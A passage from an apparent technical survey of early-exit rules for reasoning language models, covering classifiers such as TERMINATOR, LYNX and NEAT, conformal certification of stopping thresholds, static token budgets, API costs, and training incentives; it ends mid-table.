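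Word frequencies also differed before and after the answer. "Hmm" was more frequent before it in 63.9% of traces and "okay" in 91.5%, while "another" was more common afterwards. The figure for "okay" is probably high partly because many traces open with "Okay, so". "Alternatively" was more frequent after the answer in 80.4% of traces on mathematics problems but in only 19.2% of those on programming, so a rule that counted such words would need different settings for different subjects.

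### A prediction at every token

TERMINATOR consists of a copy of the model's last layer with a small output layer on top. It uses the model's last-layer hidden states to predict, for each token, the probability that the eventual answer has already appeared. The training label is 0 before the answer appears and 1 from then on. Marking only the answer's position could leave a trace with one positive label among 32,000 tokens, and a classifier that always predicted 0 would then be almost perfectly accurate.

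The copied layer contains attention, so each prediction can draw on the whole trace so far. Versions without it scored 10–17% lower on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives both labels equal weight.

The software inserts the end-of-thinking token when at least six of the last ten tokens have a probability above 0.7. Nagle and colleagues tested this rule on two Qwen3 models and two Ministral 3 models from Mistral. Each cell gives accuracy with full reasoning, accuracy with TERMINATOR and, in parentheses, the average reduction in trace length.

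| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.1% → 90.7% (55%) | 74.4% → 69.4% (29%) | 94.9% → 95.7% (30%) | 58.0% → 55.7% (14%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.0% → 90.7% (53%) | 79.9% → 74.2% (29%) | 96.9% → 97.1% (29%) | 60.2% → 59.6% (13%) |
| Ministral 3 8B | 93.5% → 89.1% (52%) | about 92.5% → 79.1% (32%) | 97.1% → 96.5% (33%) | 63.4% → 58.2% (23%) |
| Ministral 3 14B | 93.0% → 90.2% (56%) | 88.1% → 84.2% (37%) | 97.5% → 97.8% (29%) | 62.9% → 61.2% (24%) |

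The paper's headline range of 14–55% for token reduction comes from Qwen3-8B. Across all four models, the range is 13–56%. These figures average the percentage reduction for each trace, so short traces count as much as long ones. On AIME 2025, the average reduction for Qwen3-8B was 29%, but its average token count fell by only 24%, from 14,499 to 10,970.

With TERMINATOR, accuracy stayed about the same on HumanEval but fell by 4 to 13 percentage points on AIME 2025. A rule that always stopped just after the model's eventual answer first appeared should lose very little accuracy, so the AIME losses suggest that TERMINATOR often stopped too soon. The exit positions for Qwen3-8B support this. On MATH-500, the answer usually appeared in the first 70% of the trace, and the median exit then came six or seven tokens later. On AIME 2025, the answer first appeared in the last fifth of the trace in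 34% of cases, and in those cases the median exit came before the answer. When stopped early, the model also occasionally gives a different answer from the one it had just reached.

TERMINATOR balanced accuracy and trace length better than the other exit rules in most comparisons. On Ministral 3 8B, however, Dynasor averaged 85.6% accuracy and shortened traces by 26%, while TERMINATOR averaged 80.7% and shortened them by 35%. On a sample of MATH-500 problems, TERMINATOR cut Qwen3-8B's average response time from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds, even though its classifier slowed generation by 10.8%.

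TERMINATOR did much worse in a separate test by Nguyen and colleagues, who retrained it for five other models. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 distillation of DeepSeek-R1, average accuracy on mathematics and science questions fell from 76.6% to 28.6%. They had trained it only on mathematics, and their labels came from a search for positions where a forced exit was valid rather than from the procedure that locates the eventual answer. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the original classifier, but it suggests that the design does not work well with just any labels.

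### Forced exits at "hmm" and "wait"

In *LYNX*, Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues (2025) trained a rule that can stop the model only when it writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". To label the training data, they let the model write a full trace for each problem, cut the trace just before each cue word, ended the thinking there and had the model give a final answer. The label is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This requires an answer key but no second model.

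The probe is a small neural network that combines the hidden states of two middle layers and the last layer at the cue word. All training problems came from MATH. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen distillation, there were 2,800 problems for training the probe and 1,400 for setting the threshold. There were half as many of each for QwQ-32B and Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron.

One of the paper's examples shows how this label differs from TERMINATOR's. Dolly has two books, Pandora has one, and each reads all three. The question is how many books they "collectively read", and the answer key says 6. With full reasoning, the model reached 6, then considered whether the question meant distinct books, and answered 3. LYNX stopped it at a "wait" before that point, and it answered 6. A rule that waits for the model's eventual answer would have waited for 3.

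### A conformal threshold

Because probe scores can be poorly calibrated, Akgül and colleagues set the threshold with split conformal prediction, which uses the probe's errors on problems outside its training set. For a cue with score p, the error is 1 − p if stopping there was safe and p if it was not.

Suppose there are nine such cues:

| Was stopping safe? | Probe scores | Errors |
|---|---|---|
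| Yes | 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40 |
| No | 0.05, 0.20, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.05, 0.20, 0.70, 0.90 |

With n cues and a chosen confidence level c, the rule sorts the errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (n + 1)c, rounded up, as the cutoff. For c = 80%, this is the eighth error, 0.70. At a new cue, the rule keeps every label whose error would be at most 0.70. A score of 0.60 leaves both labels possible, since the errors would be 0.40 and 0.60, so the model continues. A score of 0.85 rules out "unsafe", because that error would be 0.85, and the trace ends. For c = 90%, the cutoff rises to 0.90, so a score of 0.85 no longer ends the trace.

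If new cues resemble the old ones, the rule keeps the true label at least 80% of the time. It exits prematurely only when it discards the true label "unsafe", so premature exits can occur at no more than 20% of cues. The share of exits that are premature can be much higher. If the rule stops at 10 of 100 cues and 5 of those exits are premature, only 5% of cues lead to a premature exit, but half of the exits are wrong. The limit also applies to each cue separately, whereas Lee and colleagues' e-process limits false alarms over a whole trace.

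The version described here fits the paper's worked examples and results better than the paper's printed formula does. In the examples, the model stops only when "safe" is the one remaining label, and in the results, a higher confidence level saves fewer tokens. The printed formula takes the cutoff from the safe cues alone. That would limit how many safe exits the rule misses, and a higher confidence level would make the rule stop more readily.

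### From mathematics to other questions

Akgül and colleagues used each probe unchanged on all their benchmarks. These are the results with ordinary sampling at a confidence level of 95%:

| Questions | Qwen distillation, 1.5B | Tokens saved | QwQ-32B | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.4% → 78.2% | 30% | 95.0% → 92.5% | 33% |
| MATH-500 | 81.8% → 80.0% | 32% | 91.0% → 87.8% | 28% |
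| AMC 2023 (40 problems) | 75.0% → 70.0% | 33% | 90.0% → 85.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 16.7% → 16.7% | 18% | 60.0% → 60.0% | 33% |
| CommonsenseQA | 42.2% → 42.4% | 8% | 85.0% → 85.2% | 31% |

CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, is the only test outside mathematics. QwQ-32B lost no accuracy on it, but such questions may need little reasoning. Lowering the confidence level to 80% raised QwQ-32B's saving on GSM8K to 58% and reduced its accuracy to 82.5%.

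LYNX's largest accuracy gains occur with greedy decoding, where the small distilled model scored 68.0% on MATH-500 with full reasoning and 76.2% with LYNX. The same model scored 81.8% with ordinary sampling and no LYNX, so most of the gain reflects a poor baseline. Nemotron's improvement on GSM8K from 65.0% to 85.5% has a similar cause, since its full traces averaged 12,965 tokens under a limit of 13,000 and many never reached an answer.

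Whether LYNX beats DEER, a rule based on provisional answers, depends on the model. For the small distilled model on MATH-500, LYNX at 90% confidence scored 77.0% and saved 43% of the tokens, while DEER scored 68.0% and saved 41%. For QwQ-32B, DEER did better, scoring 91.6% and saving 22%, while LYNX at 97% confidence scored 89.2% and saved 21%.

### Neurons active at the end of thinking

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NEAT*, built an exit rule without labelling any checkpoints. They looked for neurons, the individual units in a model's layers, that raise the probability of the end-of-thinking token when the model ends a trace by itself. From 20 traces on MATH problems, they kept the neurons that did this consistently and were active mainly late in the trace, then averaged their activity at the moment of stopping. While the model reasons, NEAT compares their current activity with this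 average. It ends the trace if the similarity is above 0.6, and only blocks words such as "wait" and "but" if the similarity is between 0.4 and 0.6.

NEAT thus counts reasoning as sufficient when the model's state resembles the one in which it usually stops. On four mathematics and science benchmarks, it reduced token use by 22–28% for four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and average accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point. Blocking words accounts for much of the saving. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation on MATH-500, NEAT reduced the average response from 3,743 tokens to 2,914, while blocking words alone reduced it to 3,058 and early exits alone to 3,232.

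### What the classifiers pick up

TERMINATOR's classifier may rely partly on position in the trace, because its training label changes from 0 to 1 once and never changes back. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) tested how much position explains the success of probes at identifying the function of a reasoning passage. Relative position alone was a good predictor of passages that state the final answer, but hidden states were better for every type of passage in all three models. An exit rule can't use relative position during generation, because the final length of the trace is still unknown, but the number of tokens so far is a rough substitute. Nagle and colleagues' ablations do not include a classifier that uses only this number.

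Hidden states reveal more than vocabulary and confidence can explain. When Yuan and colleagues predicted from the first step of a solution whether the answer would be correct, hidden states gave a ROC-AUC 0.197 higher than the words did. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, the probabilities of the first 48 tokens predicted correctness at about chance level (0.515), while hidden states scored 0.758. Neither study tested an exit rule, so TERMINATOR and LYNX may still depend on simpler clues.

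The difficulty of the question is one such clue. In a LYNX example, the model had to add two bolts of blue fibre and half as many of white. The probe already gave 0.84 at the first "hmm", when the model had only restated the question. On another word problem, the score rose from 0.03 at the first cue to about 1 after the model found the answer, so the probe also responds to progress within a trace.

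Nagle and colleagues found the same confidence peak and word shifts around TERMINATOR's predicted exits as around the labelled answers, and took this as evidence that the classifier had learned these signals. But the median distance between the predicted exit and the labelled answer was only seven tokens, so the patterns would appear around the predicted exits whatever information the classifier used.

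Ablations help show how much of the trace a classifier needs. Scalena and colleagues' commitment probes worked better with the latest token's hidden state than with an average over recent tokens, but letting the probe draw on up to 256 tokens also helped. Nagle and colleagues also trained a version of TERMINATOR that could stop only at the end of a paragraph. For Qwen3-8B, its average accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 77.9% for the original, but it also stopped much earlier, keeping 24% of the trace instead of 68%. They conclude that predictions at every token are necessary, though a stricter threshold might have recovered much of the paragraph version's lost accuracy.

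### Access and training data

All these rules need open weights, but their training requirements differ widely:

| Rule | What it uses while running | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' probe | last-layer hidden state at the end of an intermediate answer | up to 1,000 questions per dataset, an answer key and a second model to grade answers |
| TERMINATOR | last-layer hidden states at every token | about 110,000 traces and a second model to locate answers |
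| LYNX | hidden states from three layers at cue words | 2,100 to 4,200 problems, an answer key and a forced answer at every cue |
| NEAT | activity of selected neurons at every token | 20 traces |

Each new model needs its own classifier or set of neurons. Training on one subject can also limit the savings on another. When Nagle and colleagues trained TERMINATOR only on programming and tested it on GPQA, it kept 96% of the trace.

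Both kinds of label are hard to apply to open-ended tasks. An essay or a plan doesn't first appear as a finished answer at a single point in the trace, and there is no answer key for checking a forced answer. NEAT requires neither kind of label, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on mathematics and multiple-choice science questions.

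## What early exit saves and what it loses

Papers on exit rules usually report the average share of tokens saved and the average change in accuracy. A rule that saves 40% of tokens and loses two points of accuracy is hard to rank against one that saves 25% and loses half a point. A fair comparison holds every rule to the same limit on accuracy loss and includes the simplest alternative, a static budget that cuts off every trace at the same number of tokens.

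### Counting lost answers

Accuracy can hide the correct answers that early exit loses. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the 14-billion-parameter distillation with DEER lost 25 correct answers and gained 26. Dong and colleagues count only the losses in their lost-correct risk, which is the share of all questions that full reasoning answers correctly and early exit does not. Here it is 25 out of 198, or 12.6%.

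The two measures are related as follows:

accuracy of full reasoning − accuracy with early exit = share lost − share gained

Accuracy can't fall by more than the lost-correct risk, because the share gained can't be negative. A rule with a risk of at most 5% lowers accuracy by at most five percentage points, and usually by less.

### Certifying a limit on losses

An operator can estimate a rule's risk by running the rule on calibration questions with known answers and also letting the model finish its reasoning on each one. The estimate may be too low by chance. For example, a rule with a true risk of 8% loses five or fewer of 100 calibration questions about 18% of the time, and would then seem to meet a 5% target.

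*Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a method that guards against this by treating the choice of a threshold as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the rule's true risk is above the target α. If the rule loses k of n calibration questions, the p-value is the probability of so few losses when the risk is exactly α:

p = Pr[Bin(n, α) ≤ k]

The operator certifies the rule if p is at most δ, the accepted chance of a mistake. With α and δ both at 5%, a rule that loses none of n calibration questions has a p of 0.95ⁿ. This is 0.051 for 58 questions and 0.0485 for 59, so certification requires at least 59 questions. A rule that loses one question needs 93. With 250 questions the test allows six losses, or 2.4%, which is why certified rules tend to lose far fewer questions than their target allows.

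Testing many thresholds raises the chance that an unsafe one passes. To limit this risk, fixed-sequence testing starts with the most conservative threshold, moves to less conservative ones, and stops at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in the sequence does, which happens at most 5% of the time. The operator can then choose the passing threshold that uses the least compute. Testing two kinds of rule means splitting the 5% between them, which raises the minimum number of questions from 59 to 72.

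*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that such a guarantee holds regardless of the underlying model's quality. A poor classifier reduces the savings because few of its thresholds pass, but the certified ones are no less safe. The guarantee requires later questions to come from the same distribution as the calibration questions.

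### A static budget and a learned rule

In the November 2026 version of their study, Dong and colleagues certified several kinds of exit rule in this way. They used four models: Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and 8-billion-parameter Llama distillations of DeepSeek-R1. The five benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects) and AQuA (multiple-choice word problems in mathematics). They tested 15 of the 20 possible combinations of model and benchmark. For each one, they randomly split the evaluation set into calibration and test halves 50 times and averaged the results.

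All these questions have short answers that a program can grade. The researchers also tried two tasks with longer answers, including sorting lists of words, but left them out of the comparison because 24% of the provisional answers hit the 48-token limit.

Their learned rule, LearnStop, can stop the model at 14 checkpoints between 0 and 12,288 tokens. At each one it requests a provisional answer and computes eight features:

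- the logarithm of the number of tokens so far, and the number of the checkpoint
- the average log-probability and average entropy of the answer's tokens
- whether the answer repeats the previous one, how many times in a row it has appeared, and its share of all the answers so far
- how often words such as "wait" occur in the reasoning

A logistic regression uses these to estimate the probability that stopping is safe. During training, a checkpoint counts as safe if the provisional answer is right or if full reasoning also leads to a wrong answer. The static budget needs no training and requests only one answer.

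Four simpler rules each use one signal: the confidence of the provisional answer (as in DEER), its entropy (the quantity behind EAT), the number of identical answers in a row, or a sudden rise in confidence. The researchers certified these four together and chose the threshold that used the fewest tokens. The table gives the tokens saved at a 5% risk target.

| Questions | Model | Single-signal rules | Static budget | LearnStop |
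|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 19.8% | 34.1% | 45.7% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 33.6% | 50.6% |
| | Qwen distillation, 7B | 3.1% | 16.5% | 8.2% |
| | Llama distillation, 8B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 10.2% | 18.3% | 28.7% |
| | Qwen distillation, 7B | 9.7% | 22.9% | 18.8% |
| | Llama distillation, 8B | 9.4% | 21.2% | 14.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-8B | 16.6% | 31.1% | 26.0% |
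| | Qwen3-32B | 25.6% | 33.4% | 19.2% |
| | Qwen distillation, 7B | 12.8% | 24.2% | 19.8% |
| | Llama distillation, 8B | 16.5% | 30.2% | 23.9% |
| AQuA | Qwen3-8B | 9.0% | 18.7% | 29.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 2.1% | 4.0% | 11.0% |
| | Qwen3-32B | 6.1% | 4.7% | 19.2% |

With the two Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, LearnStop saved 10.4 to 17.0 percentage points more than the static budget, and its accuracy was 2.4 to 2.9 points below that of full reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, the static budget saved 4.4 to 14.3 points more than LearnStop for all four models.

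The smaller differences are uncertain. On newly sampled traces, LearnStop led in one of three runs for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, but it led by at least 15.7 points in all three runs for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K.

The GSM8K results for the two distillations depend on which answer is used as the reference for full reasoning. The researchers used a provisional answer requested at the end of the trace, but these models do much of their work in the visible response. When the answer in that response was the reference, LearnStop beat the static budget for both models.

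### Confident errors and cautious thresholds

The single-signal rules saved less than the static budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. Provisional answers added only 0.8–7.2% to the reasoning tokens, too little to explain the difference.

Confident wrong answers are the likely cause. Suppose a confidence threshold of 0.95 stops the model early on 60 of 100 questions, and six of those answers are wrong where full reasoning would have been right. The risk is 6% across all 100 questions, so an operator with a lower target has to raise the threshold. If wrong answers are common even among the highest scores, a threshold strict enough to meet the target stops very few traces early. A static budget also loses correct answers, but it doesn't depend on confidence, and it shortens every trace that exceeds it.

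These rules are simplified versions of published ones, so the comparison doesn't rank the original systems. The confidence rule checks at fixed token counts instead of at "Wait". It also lacks the condition that DEER adds for Qwen3, and Xiang and colleagues found DEER less accurate without that condition. The entropy rule uses the level of the entropy, whereas EAT tracks how much it varies. Dong and colleagues didn't test PUMA, CoDE-Stop or TERMINATOR. Splitting the 5% chance of a mistake among four rules also made each one harder to certify, but even when tested alone, the rule based on repeated answers did worse than the static budget in 14 combinations.

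LearnStop does better on mathematics because it combines signals. For the Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, removing the two confidence features lowered its savings by 9.7 points on average, and removing the two features that track position in the trace lowered them by 5.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, however, removing the confidence features raised the savings for every model.

### Questions the model would miss anyway

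If a model gets a question wrong even with full reasoning, stopping it early can't lose a correct answer. A static budget cuts all such traces once they are long enough. A rule that stops reasoning only when the answer is confident or stable may not cut them, because a model that can't solve a problem often never reaches such an answer.

This helps the static budget most on MMLU-Pro, where the models missed 18–41% of the questions, compared with 3–8% for the Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500. Dong and colleagues attribute the static budget's lead on MMLU-Pro to the missed questions. Their figures support this for three of the four models, where missed questions account for more than half of the lead. For Qwen3-32B, which has the largest lead, they account for only 5.6 of the 14.3 points, and most of the lead comes from questions the model got right.

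LearnStop's training label is meant to take advantage of cases where stopping early doesn't reduce accuracy. The same classifier, trained to predict only whether the provisional answer was correct, saved 3.6 to 9.7 points less for the Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, and up to 16.3 points less on MMLU-Pro. But the correctness label worked better in three of the 15 combinations.

A static budget can save little even when a model misses many questions. The Qwen3 models missed 37–38% of GPQA-Diamond, but the static budget saved less than 5% there. Some answers settle very late. An answer counts as settled at the first checkpoint from which every later provisional answer is correct. Half of the questions Qwen3-8B got right had settled by 1,536 tokens, but a tenth took more than 7,500. A static budget has to be long enough for that last tenth, while LearnStop can stop sooner on the others.

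### How the risk target changes the savings

Savings rise steeply when the operator accepts more losses. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, LearnStop saved 25.2% at a 5% loss target and 66.5% at a 20% target, while the static budget's savings rose from 13.7% to 59.0%. A saving of 60% may therefore reflect a high tolerance for lost answers more than a better stopping rule. For Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, LearnStop saved 68.9% at a 15% target, but accuracy fell from 96.8% to 85.1%.

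The better rule also changed with the target. In eight of the 15 combinations, LearnStop and the static budget traded the lead at least once as the target rose from 5% to 20%. For Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, LearnStop went from 14.6 points ahead to 3.6 points behind.

Dong and colleagues recommend certifying both the static budget and LearnStop on the operator's own calibration questions, then using whichever saves more. At a 5% target, this saved 23.7% on average, compared with 20.5% for always using the static budget and 22.7% for LearnStop. It did poorly for Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, saving 7.6% when LearnStop alone saved 19.2%. With only 99 calibration questions in that test, LearnStop was allowed one loss when tested alone but none when it shared the 5% with the static budget.

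LearnStop also needs separate training questions with known answers, up to 500 per benchmark in the experiments. Generating the reasoning traces for these questions took as many tokens as LearnStop saves over 2,170 to 5,210 requests compared with the static budget. With only 50 training questions, LearnStop kept at least three-quarters of its lead in two of the seven combinations where it had led, and less than half in four.

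### The price of asking for an answer

The savings described so far are for an operator who runs the model and can branch off a provisional answer without reprocessing the reasoning. A customer who uses a model through an API may have to send the whole trace back each time they request a provisional answer, and again to resume the reasoning.

Suppose the prompt has 100 tokens, and the rule requests a five-token answer after 512, 1,024 and 2,048 reasoning tokens, stopping after the third answer. The three requests resend 3,884 tokens and the two resumptions resend another 1,736, or 5,620 in total. If a resent token costs a quarter as much as a generated one, this adds the equivalent of 1,405 generated tokens to the 2,063 that the model wrote. A static budget of 2,048 tokens resends only 2,148 tokens, which adds the equivalent of 537 generated tokens.

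Dong and colleagues calculated how high the price of input tokens can go before LearnStop loses its advantage. For the Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, the limit was between 2.6% and 7.9% of the price of a generated token. Providers that discount cached text may charge about 2.5%, and at that price frequent checks barely save money on MATH-500. At 25%, a typical price without caching, LearnStop with 14 checkpoints was never cheaper than full reasoning for Qwen3-32B on either GSM8K or MMLU-Pro.

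Using fewer checkpoints reduces the overhead of resending, but it also reduces the savings. With two checkpoints instead of 14, LearnStop's saving for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K fell from 50.6% to 23.7% when resending added no overhead.

Longer provisional answers also reduce the saving. The answers averaged 4 to 11 tokens when the software stopped the models at the first line break. Without that stop, some models added explanations, and one model's average reached 42.6 tokens. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, counting a flat 48 tokens per answer cut LearnStop's saving from 45.7% to 23.8%, below the static budget's 33.1%.

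### Response time

Published measurements differ on whether DEER makes responses faster. Dong and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues measured a 27.9–40.1% reduction in response time on two sets of mathematics problems. Min and colleagues found DEER slower than full reasoning on both the 7-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter Qwen distillations, and attributed this to its frequent requests for provisional answers. Their own method, PUMA, requests far fewer and was 1.40 and 1.28 times as fast as full reasoning on the two models, respectively.

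Dong and colleagues timed Qwen3-8B with their own rules while it handled 16 requests at once, but didn't repeat either experiment. Response time fell in proportion to the number of tokens generated. On MATH-500, LearnStop took 80% of the time of full reasoning and the static budget took 93%. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 65% and 60%. When they switched off the cache, so the software reprocessed the whole trace for every provisional answer, LearnStop's time per generated token rose to only 1.04 times that of full reasoning.

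Reprocessing the trace therefore probably doesn't explain why DEER was slow for Min and colleagues. Token counts don't explain it either, at least for the 7-billion-parameter model, where DEER used 21.5% fewer tokens overall. The cause may be the overhead of many separate calls. The two groups that measured DEER used different software, and nobody has yet timed it on both.

Averages also don't show which users benefit. On MMLU-Pro, the median response took 31 seconds with full reasoning, 32 with the static budget and 21 with LearnStop. The slowest tenth of responses took more than 139 seconds with full reasoning, 48 with the static budget and 63 with LearnStop. The static budget caps the longest responses but doesn't shorten typical ones.

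### Certified rules that use hidden states

A stopping rule that uses hidden states needs no provisional answers until it stops. Dong and colleagues tested a simple one, HiddenStop, on Qwen3-8B. At each checkpoint, it applies a linear probe to the last token's hidden state. The probe is trained on the same label as LearnStop.

| Questions | ROC-AUC of the probe | HiddenStop | Static budget | LearnStop |
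|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.69 | 14.1% | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.73 | 18.9% | 31.1% | 26.0% |

The signal is weak, and using other layers or adding features for position in the trace helped little. The choice of token may be partly responsible, as with Boppana and colleagues' single-token probes, because HiddenStop's checkpoints often fall in the middle of a sentence. HiddenStop did better when resending text was expensive. When a resent token cost a quarter as much as a generated one, HiddenStop saved 9.5% on MATH-500, compared with 7.1% for the static budget and nothing for LearnStop.

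In *Thought calibration*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had earlier combined hidden states with Learn-then-Test. They split traces into steps at paragraph breaks followed by text containing "wait" or "but", and averaged the last-layer hidden states over each step because single-token states varied too much. One probe predicted whether the current answer was correct, and another predicted whether it matched the answer the model would give at the end. They smoothed each probe's scores over ten steps.

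Wu and colleagues trained and calibrated the probes on 950 difficult questions and tested them on 50 more from the same collection. The probes cut thinking tokens by up to 60% without lowering accuracy. With 50 test questions, each answer is worth two percentage points, so a small loss in accuracy could easily go undetected. On AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500, the probes saved at most 20% of thinking tokens. The stopping rule did better than a fixed token limit on AIME and GPQA-Diamond but only matched it on MATH-500.

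The correctness probe was overconfident, as expected. The guarantee assumes that the most cautious setting is safe, but on a question the model never solves, even the final answer is wrong. Predicting the model's own final answer avoids this problem, because the full trace always ends in that answer. LearnStop handles the same problem by labeling questions the model never solves as safe to stop early on.

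The probe for the final answer shortened reasoning most on unsolvable questions. On GPQA-Diamond, it removed more text from long traces and from those that ended in a wrong answer, while the fixed limit applied whether or not the model was making progress.

Wu and colleagues' guarantee limits the average error of the probe's score at the stopping point, which is related to the share of correct answers lost by stopping early but not equal to it. Their published procedure also uses the same number for the risk limit and the allowed chance of exceeding it, so a looser limit comes with less confidence that the rule meets it.

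### A threshold for giving up

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two confidence thresholds. The model stops with an answer when its confidence reaches the upper threshold, and gives up when its confidence falls below the lower one, so that hopeless questions don't run to the token limit.

The lower threshold rises over the trace, so confidence has to keep improving:

λ₋ = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c(ω − sB)))

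Here ω is the number of tokens so far, B is the token limit, and l and u are the lowest and highest values of the threshold. c sets how steeply the threshold rises, and s sets how late. With B = 10,000, l = 0, u = 0.9, c = 0.001 and s = 0.5, a model needs a confidence of 0.04 to continue after 2,000 tokens, 0.45 after 5,000 and 0.86 after 8,000.

Each threshold has its own loss. When the model stops at the upper threshold, the loss is 1 if its answer is wrong, even if full reasoning would also have been wrong, so this loss is stricter than lost-correct risk. When the model gives up at the lower threshold, the loss is the share of provisional answers from that step onward that would have been correct. If it gives up at step 6 of 10, and only its answers at steps 8, 9 and 10 would have been right, the loss is 3/5.

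Wang and colleagues tested the benefit of the lower threshold by mixing questions that Qwen3-8B could and couldn't solve within the token limit. The lower threshold added little when there were three solvable questions for every unsolvable one. When the numbers were equal or the ratio was reversed, using it gave similar accuracy with clearly fewer tokens. Reasoning stopped at the upper threshold on most solvable questions and at the lower one on most unsolvable questions.

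Their test for safety is much more demanding than the binomial one. It adds a margin to the observed risk, based on Hoeffding's inequality:

margin = √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 17 percentage points for 50 questions. Certifying a 5% target with it takes 600 questions without a loss, compared with 59 for the binomial test. When Dong and colleagues replaced their test with Hoeffding's inequality, LearnStop's average saving fell from 22.7% to 0.9%. Only GSM8K had more than 600 calibration questions.

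If the lower threshold makes the model give up on more right answers than wrong ones, the share of errors among the remaining answers rises and can exceed the limit set for the upper threshold. Wang and colleagues expect this only when new questions differ greatly from the calibration set.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) separates the decision to show an answer from the decision to stop. Its method, Tail-CRC, gets one answer under a hard token limit, then uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens to decide whether to submit it. Tail-CRC limits the share of questions on which the system submits a wrong answer. This suits a service where a wrong answer is worse than no answer, whereas lost-correct risk does not distinguish between the two.

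### Moving a rule to new questions

All these guarantees can fail when the questions change. Dong and colleagues applied each certified rule unchanged to another benchmark with the same model, testing 44 pairs of benchmarks. The static budget and LearnStop each exceeded the 5% target in 18 pairs. When the rules for Qwen3-8B were moved from GSM8K to MATH-500, the static budget lost 22.6% of the questions and LearnStop lost 21.6%. LearnStop's features respond to each question, but it was no more reliable than the static budget in these tests.

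Trace length largely determined the result. When the calibration benchmark had shorter traces than the new one, the static budget exceeded the target in 17 of 22 pairs and LearnStop in 16. When it had longer traces, the static budget exceeded the target in one pair and LearnStop in two, but both were too conservative. The static budget then saved 6.7% on average, while one calibrated on the new benchmark would have saved 24.3%.

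Recalibrating on questions from the new benchmark brought the average risk below the target in all 44 pairs and restored the static budget's full savings. LearnStop needed retraining to regain more of its savings, and even then it saved less than the static budget for the two distillations.

Wang and colleagues found their rules more robust when moved between AIME and GPQA-Diamond. The risk stayed within the target, perhaps because their wide margin absorbed the change. The rules worked less well when moved from questions with short traces to questions with long ones, especially the lower threshold, whose shape depends on how long the model normally reasons.

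An operator can't detect such a failure from the answers users receive, because early exit leaves no full-reasoning answers to compare them with. To measure the risk, the operator has to let the model finish on a sample of questions with known answers.

### Compared with a model trained to think less

Dong and colleagues also compared their rules with AdaptThink-7B, a version of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation that its developers fine-tuned to reason less. The table shows it next to the certified rule that saved the most on the original model. The savings in the table cover both the reasoning and the visible response.

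| Questions | Original accuracy | AdaptThink accuracy (tokens saved) | Best certified rule: accuracy (tokens saved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.0% | 90.4% (36.4%) | LearnStop: 86.0% (19.6%) |
| MATH-500 | 89.0% | 89.9% (56.3%) | static budget: 86.8% (24.9%) |
| MMLU-Pro | 57.7% | 56.7% (19.6%) | static budget: 55.9% (28.5%) |

Fine-tuning was clearly better on mathematics, with larger savings and no loss of accuracy. On MMLU-Pro it saved less than the static budget, and accuracy fell by only one point, but AdaptThink missed 9.5% of all questions that the original model had answered correctly. Some of these losses are probably due to chance, because AdaptThink writes a new trace for each question, and even the original model wouldn't get exactly the same questions right on a second attempt. An exit rule cuts a trace the model has already begun, so chance causes fewer of its losses.

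## Training models to stop by themselves

Training can make a model likely to produce the end-of-thinking token sooner, without an exit rule to stop it from outside. The model learns when to stop from the reward, which usually depends only on the final answer.

### Why a reward for the answer leaves stopping late

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest reward, which is 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The check in the earlier example, which raises the number of right answers from 95 in 100 to 98, raises the average reward from 0.95 to 0.98 whether it takes 50 tokens or 5,000. Any check that corrects more answers than it spoils raises the average reward, and one that never changes an answer leaves it the same. The reward therefore provides no incentive to stop once the answer is right.

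Suppose the reward drops by a ten-thousandth of a point for each token. The same check is then worth doing only if it takes fewer than 300 tokens. A token penalty therefore implies a standard for "good enough", which the plain reward lacks.

In ordinary training, only the token limit pushes a model to be brief, because an attempt that runs out of tokens earns no reward. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) saw this effect in *AdaptThink* when they trained a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with correctness as the only reward. The average response length on MATH-500 fell to about 3,500 tokens as overlong responses disappeared, then slowly grew again.

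### Why wrong answers grow longer

The training algorithm can also lengthen responses in a way nobody intended. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, divides each attempt's contribution by its length. When right attempts score +1 and wrong ones −1, as in the earlier example with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, this gives:

| Attempt | Tokens | Effect per token |
|---|---|---|
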